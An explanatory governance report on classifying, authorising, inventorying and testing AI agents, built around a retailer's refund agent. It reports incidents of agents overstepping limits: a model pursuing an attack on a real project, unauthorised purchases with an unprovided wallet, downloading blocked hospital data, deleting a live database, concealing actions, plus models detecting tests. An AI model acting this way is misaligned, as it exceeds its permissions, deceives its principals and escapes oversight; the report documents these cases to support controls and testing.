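Mythos 5 carried on even when testers told it that its target was a real person with no part in the test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% doesn't show how often the model would behave this way from the start of a task. But starting an attack takes less skill than completing one, so the gap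 probably reflects differences in ability less than differences in behaviour, which a capability score alone wouldn't measure.

An agent can also spend money without authority. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes a test in June in which an OpenAI model bought something using a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. In its reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission, then concluded that it could use the wallet because it had found its details in public. OpenAI discovered the purchase in September.

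The total number of incidents is uncertain. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself, that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims.

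METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent both exceeded its scope and concealed something. In 5, its deception could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is, because METR chose the most interesting cases from its own tests and took 21 of the others from Anthropic's published reports. Companies that publish more will therefore appear more often.

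The breaches happened mostly in tests, several of them with safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary refund agent would exceed its limits. They more strongly suggest that a written rule may not restrain a capable agent. A buyer also cannot assume that the provider would have noticed the problem, since Anthropic admits that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe.

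The argument about permissions mostly holds despite the objection. A retailer can still decide that a very capable agent may pay no more than £50. But the agent's capability should affect how strongly the retailer enforces that limit. A C2 agent and a C4 agent may both run at A2, where they can only give advice, but the C4 agent needs stronger barriers between it and the payment system. ExxonMobil's procedure doesn't directly require this, although the company did add technical controls to keep its data agent from exceeding A3.

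For the refund agent, the payment system should enforce the limit, and the agent's login should not let it change the limit. The World Economic Forum adds that no critical limit should depend solely on oversight by another AI system. One of OpenAI's incidents supports this advice. A model downloaded hospital data without authorisation after a website had initially blocked it, and the AI model that graded its work did not consistently flag this.

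### Delegation between agents

An agent that calls another agent could also gain authority by accident. Suppose the refund agent isn't allowed to edit stock but can call an agent that is. If the second agent does whatever it is asked, the first can effectively edit stock.

The World Economic Forum's rule is that a called agent works under the intersection of its own permissions and those of the agent that called it. It may do only what both agents may do:

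| Action | Calling agent | Called agent | Called agent, while working for the caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a customer | Up to £200 | Up to £50 | Up to £50 |
| Email customers | Yes | No | No |
| Edit stock | No | Yes | No |

The called agent may therefore only issue refunds of up to £50. It can't use the caller's £200 limit, and the caller can't edit stock through the called agent.

The rule extends to longer chains. If P₁, P₂, …, Pₖ are the sets of actions permitted at each step, the last agent's authority D must satisfy

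D ⊆ P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₖ

For spending limits, this means the lowest limit in the chain applies to everyone after it. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), which gives a version of this formula, treats the result as a maximum. A retailer that becomes suspicious of an agent may reduce what it can do while its login is still valid. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* likewise recommends checking authority at every privileged action, especially after a delay or a retry. A message from another agent saying "the manager approved this" would not count as proof.

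The called agent should often get less than the intersection. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that an agent should pass on only the permissions the subtask needs. If the subtask is to refund a £32 kettle, the called agent needs permission only to refund £32 on that order, even though the intersection would allow £50 on any order.

Spending needs a further rule, because an agent can call several others at once. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires that their combined budgets stay within what the caller has left. Suppose the caller may spend £1,000 a day and has already spent £700. It can then give £50 each to at most six agents. The system also has to update the balance in one indivisible step. Otherwise two agents could both see that £50 is left and both spend it.

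Computers can easily compare £50 with £200, but many permissions are harder to compare. "Read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records", but a computer can't establish that from the wording alone. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that each field needs its own ordering of permissions. The retailer would have to decide, for instance, whether a £60 gift voucher counts as a refund. If it doesn't, an agent with a £50 refund limit might be able to send one.

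The intersection rule also blocks some useful work if it is applied strictly. A returned kettle has to go back into stock, and the refund agent calls the stock agent because it can't edit stock itself. A clerk has the same limit but can ask the warehouse to restock an item, and the warehouse acts on its own authority. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* has a similar solution: if the called agent needs more authority than the caller has, it must get a new grant from an independent source. The warehouse manager could allow the stock agent to restock any item that a scanner has recorded as returned, whoever makes the request.

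*Bounded Agents* (2026) says that existing standards for delegated logins can record a chain of parties acting for one another, but do not automatically reduce permissions at each step. Authority can also become harder to trace. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes chains in which the last agent calls a tool with a login that identifies the software but not the user it is working for. The paper finds that recent proposals agree on narrowing authority at each step, but it considers this a design intuition shared by a few early sources rather than a settled consensus.

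### Listing permissions by action

The intersection rule works only if the retailer lists permissions by action. Nobody can calculate the intersection of "medium authority" and "high authority", because neither label is a list of actions.

A single rating also hides differences between the actions one agent takes. Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes phishing emails from staff mailboxes. It can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion can permanently remove a legitimate message. Zeltser therefore sets permissions for each kind of action, based on how much harm a mistake would do and whether someone could undo it.

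The World Economic Forum sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, and wants stricter limits on irreversible ones. For an agent that handles refunds and supplier returns, the list might look like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's order | There is nothing to undo, but a leak would be permanent | Permitted |
| Email the customer to ask for a photograph | No, but a mistake costs little | Permitted |
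| Refund up to £50 | Partly, if the customer returns the money | Permitted |
| Refund more than £50 | Partly, if the customer returns the money | Conditional on a clerk's approval |
| Accept a supplier's terms | Rarely, once the supplier has relied on them | Conditional on a buyer's approval |
| Change a customer's bank details | Yes, until money goes to the wrong account | Prohibited |

Reversibility alone isn't enough to decide whether an action needs approval. Nobody can unsend the email, but an unnecessary request for a photograph does little harm, so requiring approval would waste the clerk's time.

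Reversibility also depends on how soon someone notices the mistake. Zheng and colleagues describe their data agent's repairs as reversible, but warn that an unsupervised repair could introduce errors silently. Engineers can restore the old data only once they know the repair was wrong, and by then other systems may have used the faulty data. When the retailer marks an action as reversible, it should also record who would notice a mistake and how long they would have to fix it.

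A limit on each action doesn't limit the total. If an agent wrongly pays 1,000 refunds of £50 in a day, the organisation loses £50,000 without the agent breaking its limit per refund. The Forum suggests spending caps and rate limits, mainly to control the cost of running agents, but the same tools would work for refunds. With a daily cap of £2,000, the agent would have to stop after 40 refunds of £50.

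Zeltser keeps these lists manageable by including only workflows where a mistake would be costly or hard to reverse. Similar actions can also be grouped, as long as they should all have the same permission. "Manage customer accounts" would be a bad group because it could cover both correcting a misspelt name and changing bank details.

Even a good list can miss harmful combinations of actions. Suppose one agent may update customers' bank details and another may pay refunds of up to £50. Both actions are permitted, but a fraudster who tricks the first agent could get the second to pay refunds into the wrong account. *Bounded Agents* points out that the standard login mechanisms don't restrict which authorised actions an agent may combine, or take account of what it has already done. The retailer could require a clerk to approve any refund to an account whose details changed in the past week.

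## Where the agent sits in the organisation

A rule about recently changed bank details only works if someone at the retailer knows that both agents exist. The accounts team may run one and the returns team the other, without telling anyone. An agent's organisational placement covers which process it serves, who owns it, whom it affects and which boundaries it crosses.

### Six things to record

Here is a plausible placement for each deployment of the refund agent:

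| Part | (a) Drafts for a clerk | (b) Pays up to £50 | (c) Also negotiates with suppliers' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process and its criticality | Refunds; clerks can take over at once | Refunds; a backlog builds within a day | Refunds and supplier returns; one bad deal could cost thousands |
| Owner and supervisor | Head of customer service; a clerk | Head of customer service; a clerk for large claims | Head of returns; a clerk for large claims and a buyer for supplier terms |
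| People affected | Clerks and customers | Customers | Customers and suppliers |
| Source | Bought | Bought | Bought, then extended in-house |
| Control over other agents | None | None | Can call the stock agent |
| Boundaries crossed | None | Deals directly with customers | Deals with customers and other companies' agents |

Criticality is how much the company would lose if the process stopped or went wrong. The company also has to consider how much the process depends on the agent. Payroll is critical almost everywhere, but an agent that only reminds staff to submit timesheets could stop for a week without much harm.

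An agent's owner entry often needs more than one name. The World Economic Forum wants named people to define the agent's role, grant its authority, accept its risks, supervise its consequential actions and approve changes to it. At the retailer, these duties might be split among three people. If the register has room for only one name, it should probably be that of the person who answers for the agent's results and can switch it off.

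An agent may affect people who never use it. For example, the person who lost a place in the gym class had no dealings with the agent that cancelled it.

An organisation can get an agent from its own developers, from a provider, as part of other software, or from an individual employee who built it. The source affects who can explain the agent and who can change it. A provider may update a bought agent without asking the organisation, and an employee who builds one may be the only person who understands it.

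Some agents can also start others, known as sub-agents. If someone shuts down the first agent, its sub-agents may keep running unsupervised. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends passing the shutdown signal on to every sub-agent and giving each one a time limit in case the signal fails. The World Economic Forum treats an agent and its sub-agents as one system for authorisation, so they can share one register entry that lists the parts.

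### Three deployment contexts

A company has less control over what happens when its agent deals with outsiders. The World Economic Forum distinguishes three deployment contexts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, has three similar tiers:

| Forum's context | Gradient Institute's tier | Basis for trust between agents | Risks that this tier adds | Who can apply controls |
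|---|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Singular governance | One company governs them all | Errors that spread between agents, and behaviour that no agent shows alone | The company |
| Several organisations on one platform | Federated governance | A shared framework vouches for them | Conflicting aims, and agents that the company can't inspect | The company and whoever runs the framework |
| Several platforms with no central authority | Open environments | Each agent has to verify the others, or distrust them | Agents that nobody can identify, and harmful behaviour across large groups of agents | The company, plus collective efforts such as voluntary standards |

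Deployment (a) belongs in the top row. The place of deployment (c) depends on how the suppliers connect. If they all trade on one marketplace that sets the rules, it belongs in the middle row. If each supplier uses its own platform but all have signed a common agreement with the retailer, the agreement makes the governance federated. The Forum's wording, however, points to the third context, because there are several platforms and no central authority. The register should therefore record who sets the rules as well as how many platforms there are.

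Deployment (b) is a single-organisation deployment as long as the only agent is the retailer's, but a customer might send their own agent to claim the refund. The Gradient Institute warns that companies may misclassify customer-facing systems for this reason. It also holds that a company enters the wider tiers by choosing to operate there, but here the customer makes the choice. The retailer may not notice, since an email from an agent can look like one from a person.

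### Risks and controls across company boundaries

The Gradient Institute traces harm from a risk factor, which makes failure more likely, through the failure itself to its consequences. Suppose the refund agent writes to a supplier's agent, "We want to return the kettles from the March delivery." The retailer wants to return the 40 cracked ones, but the supplier's agent arranges to collect all 400. The risk factor is that the agents communicate in free text. Four kinds of control could help:

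- Prevention: the agents fill in a form with fields for product, quantity and reason, and have to ask about any blank field.
- Recovery: either company can cancel the collection within a day.
- Assurance: the retailer tests the other controls by sending incomplete or contradictory messages on purpose.
- Foundational controls: both agents have verified identities, and both companies keep logs. The other controls depend on these, because nobody can cancel or investigate a deal without a record of it.

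The retailer could impose all four within its own business. With a supplier, it needs agreement on the form and the right to cancel, and it may need to see the supplier's logs.

A form is better at preventing misunderstandings than lies. The supplier's agent could complete every field and still falsely claim that the kettles left its warehouse undamaged, so the retailer would need separate evidence, such as photographs from its own warehouse.

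The two agents may also have different authority. The supplier's agent might be free to settle claims of up to £5,000, while the refund agent needs a buyer's approval for any terms. The supplier could then treat the deal as final before the buyer has seen it. The World Economic Forum points out mismatches like this but has no general rule for resolving them. The companies could agree in advance that no deal is final until both sides confirm it.

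There is little experience to draw on. The Gradient Institute consulted companies up to mid-2026 and found that few deliberately coordinated several agents, and that those with outward-facing agents mostly kept them to narrow jobs. It cites a study in which miscoordination between agents caused about a third of failures in multi-agent systems. That figure doesn't show how often agents from competing businesses would fail.

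### Comparing an agent with a new employee

Larsen, in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, advises companies to bring in agents "with the same rigour as a new employee". The comparison depends on three premises:

1. Companies manage the risk of new staff with a defined job, limited access and a probation period.
2. Agents resemble staff in the relevant way, because they act for the company in situations that nobody fully specified in advance.
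3. These measures work because of how the company organises the job, so they don't depend on the worker being human.

If all three premises are true, the same measures should manage the risk of an agent. Premise 1 is true but incomplete, because employers also rely on contracts and on people wanting to keep their jobs. Premise 2 seems right for agents that choose their own steps. Premise 3 is doubtful because it holds better for some measures than for others.

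An agent can be given a defined job, as an employee can, but its job description has to be more explicit because it may guess at missing details that a new assistant would probably ask about. In an example from the Gradient Institute, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent without a departure city or a class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport.

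Limiting access works well for agents because software can enforce the limits. Probation works only partly. The World Economic Forum recommends starting agents on work where mistakes are minor and reversible, then extending their authority as evidence builds up. But while a clerk is still the same person after three good months, a provider can replace an agent's model overnight, so the retailer should repeat at least some of its tests after a model update.

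Other parts of employment do not carry over. An agent has no clear legal status and no career to lose, so the retailer can't rely on an employment contract or the threat of dismissal. Two more differences matter:

- Responsibility. A clerk who approves a fraudulent refund can explain the decision and answer for it. An agent can produce an explanation too, but the Gradient Institute notes that a model's stated reasoning may not match what it acts on. A person therefore has to answer for the agent.
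- Independence. Twenty clerks are twenty different people, while twenty copies of an agent share the same flaws.

The last difference is easy to underestimate because it doesn't change the average number of mistakes. Suppose each of 20 clerks has a 5% chance of misreading a new returns policy, independently of the others. On average, one clerk misreads it, and the chance that ten or more do is about 1 in 90 million. If the retailer instead uses 20 identical copies of an agent with the same 5% chance, the average is still one, but there is a 1 in 20 chance that all the copies misread the policy, and otherwise none do.

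Real cases are less extreme, because clerks share training and copy each other's habits, and agents vary from run to run. Still, the World Economic Forum warns that one weakness in a model could affect all of a company's agents at once.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. The Gradient Institute cites a comparison of over 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. It also describes a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file named after the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

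Comparing an agent to an employee is useful when setting the agent up, but it is a poor guide to how quickly a company can relax its checks on the agent, since people earn trust partly through qualities that agents lack.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the finance team starts using customer service's refund agent to match refunds against bank statements. This is a new deployment, and the World Economic Forum would give it its own authorisation record. Finance should own the new use, and customer service should continue to own the original one. Somebody also has to own the shared parts, such as the model and the login.

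Sharing memory is riskier, because the agent could include finance data in a reply to a customer. The Gradient Institute cites tests in which models leaked private information in about 40% of meeting summaries involving several parties, despite explicit privacy instructions. The retailer should separate the two memories and log which department each task is for. If it can't, treating both uses as one deployment with access to everything would be safer.

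**A vendor's agent can arrive in a software update.** An update to the helpdesk software the retailer already uses adds an agent that reads customers' messages and sends replies. The retailer didn't choose to buy the agent, so nobody assessed it. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists new features in existing software among the ways that agents arrive without formal approval.

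The agent's source is "embedded in other software", and its natural owner is whoever manages the helpdesk contract. That person has not yet accepted the agent's risks, so the retailer should keep the feature off until someone does. The context may still be a single organisation, because the Gradient Institute treats a company and the vendor that runs its agent as jointly deploying one agent, rather than as two companies whose agents interact. But the register should show that customers' messages go to the vendor.

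A personal agent can spread through a team without changing. For example, a clerk builds an agent to summarise the complaints she handles. Her colleagues like it, and soon twelve people rely on it. The agent now affects a team instead of one user, and the clerk has become the owner of a business system without agreeing to it.

The World Economic Forum would bring such an agent under formal governance once it connects to company systems, works across teams or takes consequential actions. The first condition may be too broad, because an agent that reads complaints from the company's database would meet it on its first day. A company could ask for a two-line entry when an employee builds an agent and a full assessment when a second person starts using it.

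Running the agent on the clerk's login creates another problem. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) describes data from Nudge Security, a security company, on agents that employees build in everyday office software. These agents often run on their creator's access, so the logs record their actions as the employee's. An agent may also keep that access when its creator changes jobs. If the clerk moves to the warehouse, her agent might go on reading complaints. If the IT department closes her account without knowing about the agent, the twelve people who use it may lose it.

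### Inventories and identifiers

An inventory, or registry, lists a company's deployments and their profiles. It should include the model each deployment uses, so that when a provider reports a flaw in a model, the company can find every affected deployment, including those their owners think are unrelated.

An identifier is a unique, lasting label for an agent, like a staff number. The Gradient Institute recommends giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier, linked to a named owner. If two copies of the refund agent both refund the same kettle, a log entry that reads only "refund agent" won't show which copy issued the second refund.

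Many organisations don't give their agents separate identities. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey in which 36% of organisations gave agents their own identity, 43% used shared accounts and 31% let agents act under a person's identity. Respondents could choose several answers, so these groups overlap.

Identifiers are harder to manage across companies, because each company issues its own. The World Economic Forum points to proposals such as the Agent Name Service, which would give agents persistent identities that other organisations can look up. It also suggests an "agent passport", with claims about an agent's identity, authorisation and legal compliance that another company's software could check. A passport could show the retailer which supplier an agent works for, but not whether the agent's information about the kettles was accurate.

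No single search will find every agent. A scan of the company's own code can miss agents inside bought software. Help Net Security's *Your enterprise AI footprint is about three times bigger* (2026) reports that the security company Snyk scanned 3,044 business environments and found that nearly half of the companies declared no AI models in their code but used AI through outside services and packages. Security software on staff laptops can also miss agents that run entirely on a vendor's servers. The retailer could look for those agents in the records of what its staff have allowed outside software to access.

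### How many companies know what agents they run

Several surveys have asked about this, and most of the sponsors sell products that address the problem:

| Sponsor and date | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token Security, January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | 82% had discovered an unknown agent or workflow in the past year |
| Aembit, January 2026 | 228 IT and security professionals | 9% had no clear owner for agents' identity and access |
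| Dataiku, July 2026 | 685 chief information officers in eight countries | 84% said staff create agents faster than IT can manage them |
| Zenity, 2026 | 445 IT and security professionals | 54% reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents |

Cloud Security Alliance (2026), the industry group that ran the survey, announced that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents. In a later article, it specified that these organisations had discovered at least one agent or automated workflow in the past year that their security or IT staff had not known about. Once discovered, the agents were no longer unknown, and some of the workflows might not count as agents under a strict definition.

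In the same survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents. At least half must have given both answers (82 + 68 − 100 = 50), and the Alliance takes this overlap as a sign of misplaced confidence. That may be right, but a company that searches thoroughly will also find more agents and have better grounds for confidence.

Fewer companies keep a current list. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 21% had a real-time inventory and 32% had records that weren't real-time. A further 32% planned to build one within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. Strata Identity, which commissioned the survey, says it ran in September and October 2025, so more companies may have inventories by now.

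The evidence that AI agents lack a clear owner is weaker than the headlines suggest. In the survey covered by Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, only 9% of respondents reported no clear owner, although the article's full title says that at most companies, nobody knows. Most of the rest named a department, but they differed on which one: Baron reports security at 28%, development or engineering at 21% and IT at 19%. The question was about who decides how agents log in and what they can reach, so the answers don't show how many agents have a named owner. 15% were unsure who is responsible when an agent does something unintended.

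The Cloud Security Alliance's press release for that survey, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), also overstates one result. The survey found that 32% could tell agents' actions from people's "very clearly", but the other 68% may include some who could do so fairly clearly. It also found that 69% agreed they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it.

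A broader survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne covered 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that 37% said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. The figure covers chatbots and other AI as well as agents.

Estimates of the number of agents in a company vary widely. Wprost's *AI-Agent sprawl* reports that two-thirds of the officers in the Dataiku survey thought their companies had more than 50. Help Net Security describes data that Nudge Security collected by monitoring its customers' software, where the median was seven among organisations with at least one agent. The two sources cover different companies and define agents differently, and Nudge can count only the agents its tools detect. Zenity's *Enterprise AI Security Starts With AI Agents* reports unsanctioned agents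 in a range of 1 to 100, which groups companies that have one with companies that have dozens.

An agent that nobody retires may keep its access long after its project ends. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents clearly documented what their agents were for, but only 21% had a formal process for retiring them.

To estimate how many agents it has missed, the retailer can use a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose it finds 40 agents in its access records and 30 by asking staff, and 20 of them appear on both lists. Staff have named half of the agents in the access records. If they have also named half of all agents, the total is about 60 (40 × 30 / 20). The two lists contain 50 different agents, so about 10 are still missing. The real number is probably higher, because staff may also have forgotten the agents that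 leave no trace in the access records.

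## Using the classification to decide what to test

Once the retailer knows which agents it runs, it can use their profiles to choose tests. Each dimension calls for a different kind:

| Dimension | What to test | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Task success on realistic cases | Refund the £32 kettle, and refuse a claim that arrives too late |
| Breadth | Requests at the edge of the job and beyond it | A customer asks for help with another shop's toaster |
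| Capability | Harder cases, and ways around the limits | Switch off the payment tool and see whether the agent looks for another way to pay |
| Predictability | The same case many times, then the same case reworded | Run one claim 20 times and compare the amounts |
| Surroundings | Faults, outdated records and hostile messages | The payment system times out after the money has gone |
| Autonomy | Long unattended runs, and requests for help | Leave the agent with 500 claims overnight and see which ones it holds for a clerk |
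| Authority | Attempts at forbidden actions | A customer says that a manager has approved £500 |
| Organisational placement | Hand-offs and escalation | Escalate a large claim on a Friday evening and time the clerk's response |

The three refund deployments need different amounts of each test. In (a), the retailer should test the clerks as carefully as the agent, because the clerks are responsible for stopping bad refunds. In (b), the tests of authority and long runs matter most. Deployment (c) also needs a mock supplier agent that makes misleading offers.

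*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes a similar method for banks. It describes each deployment by its autonomy, the setting it should work in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls that contain it. Each description leads to tests that the deployment can fail. For example, the claim about its setting is false if the agent keeps working after a request takes it outside that setting.

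They also set floors, which are minimum results an agent must meet however good its average is. An agent that handles 99% of claims correctly but once pays £51 without approval would fail. If the agent tries to pay £51 and the payment system blocks it, the tester should record both the attempt and the block, because together they show that the limit works but the agent doesn't keep to it unaided.

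Hand-off tests also measure the person who takes over. Hsu and colleagues time how long that person takes to acknowledge a request for help and how long they take to gain proper control. A clerk might open an escalated claim within two minutes but need another twenty to understand it, because the agent passed on only the customer's last message. The test should also record what the agent did in the meantime.

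### Why test the whole deployment

A model can do well in its provider's tests and still pay the wrong refunds at the retailer. For instance, if the agent's policy tool returns last year's rules, the model will apply the wrong deadline even if it reads them correctly. The provider's tests wouldn't reveal this, because they don't include the retailer's policy, logins or clerks.

Hsu and colleagues attach test results to an agent's exact configuration, which covers its model version, surrounding software, tools and logins, where it runs and who owns it. Testing is necessary because documents alone don't show what an agent can do. For example, a policy may limit an agent to read-only access while its login allows it to change records.

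Testing agents separately can miss what they do together. One agent might retrieve account data, a second prepare a payment and a third submit it, although none of them could make the payment alone.

The provider's results are still useful, because a model that can't follow a simple policy in the provider's tests won't follow the retailer's. But the World Economic Forum notes that most agent benchmarks come from research settings, with predefined tasks and static environments, and rarely include changing workflows or unclear definitions of success. The Forum adds that deployers often lack the resources to design thorough benchmarks, so they may need the provider's help.

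Full tests for every deployment could be very expensive. At the bank BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents on one platform. For companies like this, Hsu and colleagues suggest a single test of the platform's limits, such as the highest autonomy it allows any agent. Each agent's record can then refer to that result, but if one agent breaks through a limit, the result no longer holds for any of them. The shared test covers only containment, so somebody still has to check whether each agent does its job well.

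### What predictability means

Predictability is how accurately someone can tell in advance what an agent will do. The Forum defines it by determinism, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. An agent can have either property without the other.

A deterministic system can surprise people. For example, the retailer's old overnight script might read dates with the month first. If a kettle arrived on 3 April, which the warehouse writes as 03/04, and the customer claimed on 10 April, the script would take the delivery date as 4 March, count 37 days and refuse the claim. It would give the same result every time, even though nobody at the retailer expected it.

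A system that varies can also be reliable within limits. The refund agent may word each email differently and check the policy first on some runs and the order first on others. If it pays £32 every time, and the payment system blocks anything over £50, the retailer can still predict the effect on its accounts.

The Forum labels a robot vacuum cleaner deterministic, although the cleaner's routes are unspecified. Its owner may not know when it will cross the hall, but can be fairly confident that it will stay within the mapped rooms and leave the floor clean. Recording "stays in the mapped rooms: yes; route: varies" would be more useful than choosing between "deterministic" and "non-deterministic".

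*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that affect how well people can anticipate an agent's behaviour. Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Predictability, as the paper defines it, is whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. The paper measures this partly by calibration, which means that when an agent says it is 80% sure, it should be right 80% of the time.

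To choose which claims a clerk should check, the retailer needs discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination means the agent reports higher confidence on the claims it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that gets 80% of claims right and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but the retailer can't use its confidence to tell which claims are more likely to be wrong.

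### How many test runs are enough

If the refund agent has a 95% chance of success on each independent run, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

An agent that fails one time in twenty would pass all eight runs of a demonstration about two times in three, so eight successes are weak evidence that an agent rarely fails.

Many more successes still leave some doubt. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

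p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

At that rate, 10,000 refunds would include about 100 failures. The agent may fail much less often, but 300 clean runs aren't enough to show that. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so the retailer would need about 3,000 clean runs to bring it down to 0.1%. If one of the original 300 runs had failed, the limit would be about 1.6%.

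Both calculations assume that the runs are independent and have the same chance of failure. To apply the results to live work, the retailer has to assume three more things:

- The test cases resemble live claims. Three hundred damaged kettles would show little about lost parcels.
- The scoring catches every failure, including a correct payment to the wrong account.
- A test run is the same unit as a live action. If each run is a whole refund, the 1% applies to refunds, not to the five tool calls inside each one.

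Testers can easily mistake repeated runs for independent results. Suppose the 300 runs test 30 claims ten times each, and the agent always gives the same answer to the same claim. The retailer then has only 30 independent results, and the highest plausible failure rate rises to nearly 10%.

The same problem affects the 66% figure. An agent could average 95% by always succeeding on 95% of claims and always failing on the rest. It would then have a 95% chance of passing all eight runs of a randomly chosen claim.

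Long tasks often break the assumption too, because one mistake can lead to others. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 runs. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If tasks about four times as long were equivalent to four independent short ones, it would have succeeded on about 33% of them (0.758⁴), but it succeeded on only 22.2%. The paper suggests that agents tend to persist with a wrong idea instead of recovering.

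The formula can also underestimate success on long tasks. Across the ten models, average success was 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, whereas the formula would give about 34% for the long ones. This comparison is rough because it averages very different models, but it suggests that the retailer should measure success on long runs directly instead of calculating it from short ones.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested agents on following a hidden chain of links with a lookup tool. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with chains of two or four steps, but its success rate fell to 87% at eight steps and 13% at sixteen. A test that stopped at four steps would have missed this drop. The tasks were artificial and most of the models were old, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current agents.

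Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell during long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Keeping less of the history made the agents' performance fall faster as tasks got longer. A company that shortens its agent's history to save money should then repeat the long tests.

### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general research tasks, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds. Each model attempted every task five times.

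They calculate consistency for a task from p, the share of attempts that succeed:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They give the example of an agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five, which scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore be very different to work with:

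| | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Right on three of five attempts at every claim | 60% | 0.04 |
| Always right on 60% of claims, always wrong on the rest | 60% | 1 |

The second agent is easier to manage. Once the retailer knows which claims it gets wrong, it can send those to a clerk.

All 15 models were only modestly consistent, and overall reliability improved little over two years of releases, although it rose more on τ-bench than on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents mostly handled technical faults well, such as a tool that timed out, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. The retailer should therefore test different wordings of the same request, such as "cancel my order" and "I don't want this any more", as well as broken connections.

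Rabanser and colleagues set temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where they could, but outcomes still varied. They attribute this to causes such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers. Setting temperature to zero in the retailer's configuration therefore doesn't guarantee identical refunds.

The customer-service results come from only 26 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24 of the original 50. Each model attempted each task five times, for 130 runs per model. Even with no serious error in 130 independent runs, the true error rate could be as high as 2.3%, and repeated attempts at the same task aren't fully independent. This uncertainty matters because incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation. The study also used only one agent design for each set of tasks, and other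 designs might be more consistent.

Agents still need separate reliability tests. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfectly accurate models would make these tests unnecessary, since an agent that is always right is also consistent, but they note that current agents are far from that. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable. A refund agent has little reason to vary its decisions, but a brainstorming assistant that gives the same ideas every time isn't much use.

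### When tests don't match live use

Agents judged capable in internal assessments have failed badly in use. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

Some of the gap comes from ordinary differences between the test and the real workplace, such as cleaner data, faster tools or clerks who know they are being watched. Hsu and colleagues want testers to list the known differences with every result. They also describe a trade-off between testing in a company's own environment, which gives results closer to live use, and testing in a shared one, which makes it easier to compare companies.

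The model may also recognise that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or real use. The score was the chance that a model rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's closed models, the newest scored highest.

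This shows that models can often spot a test when asked to, but it doesn't show that they do so unprompted or act differently as a result. Li and colleagues treat the score as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. A model that recognises a test might behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or badly because it thinks nothing it does is real.

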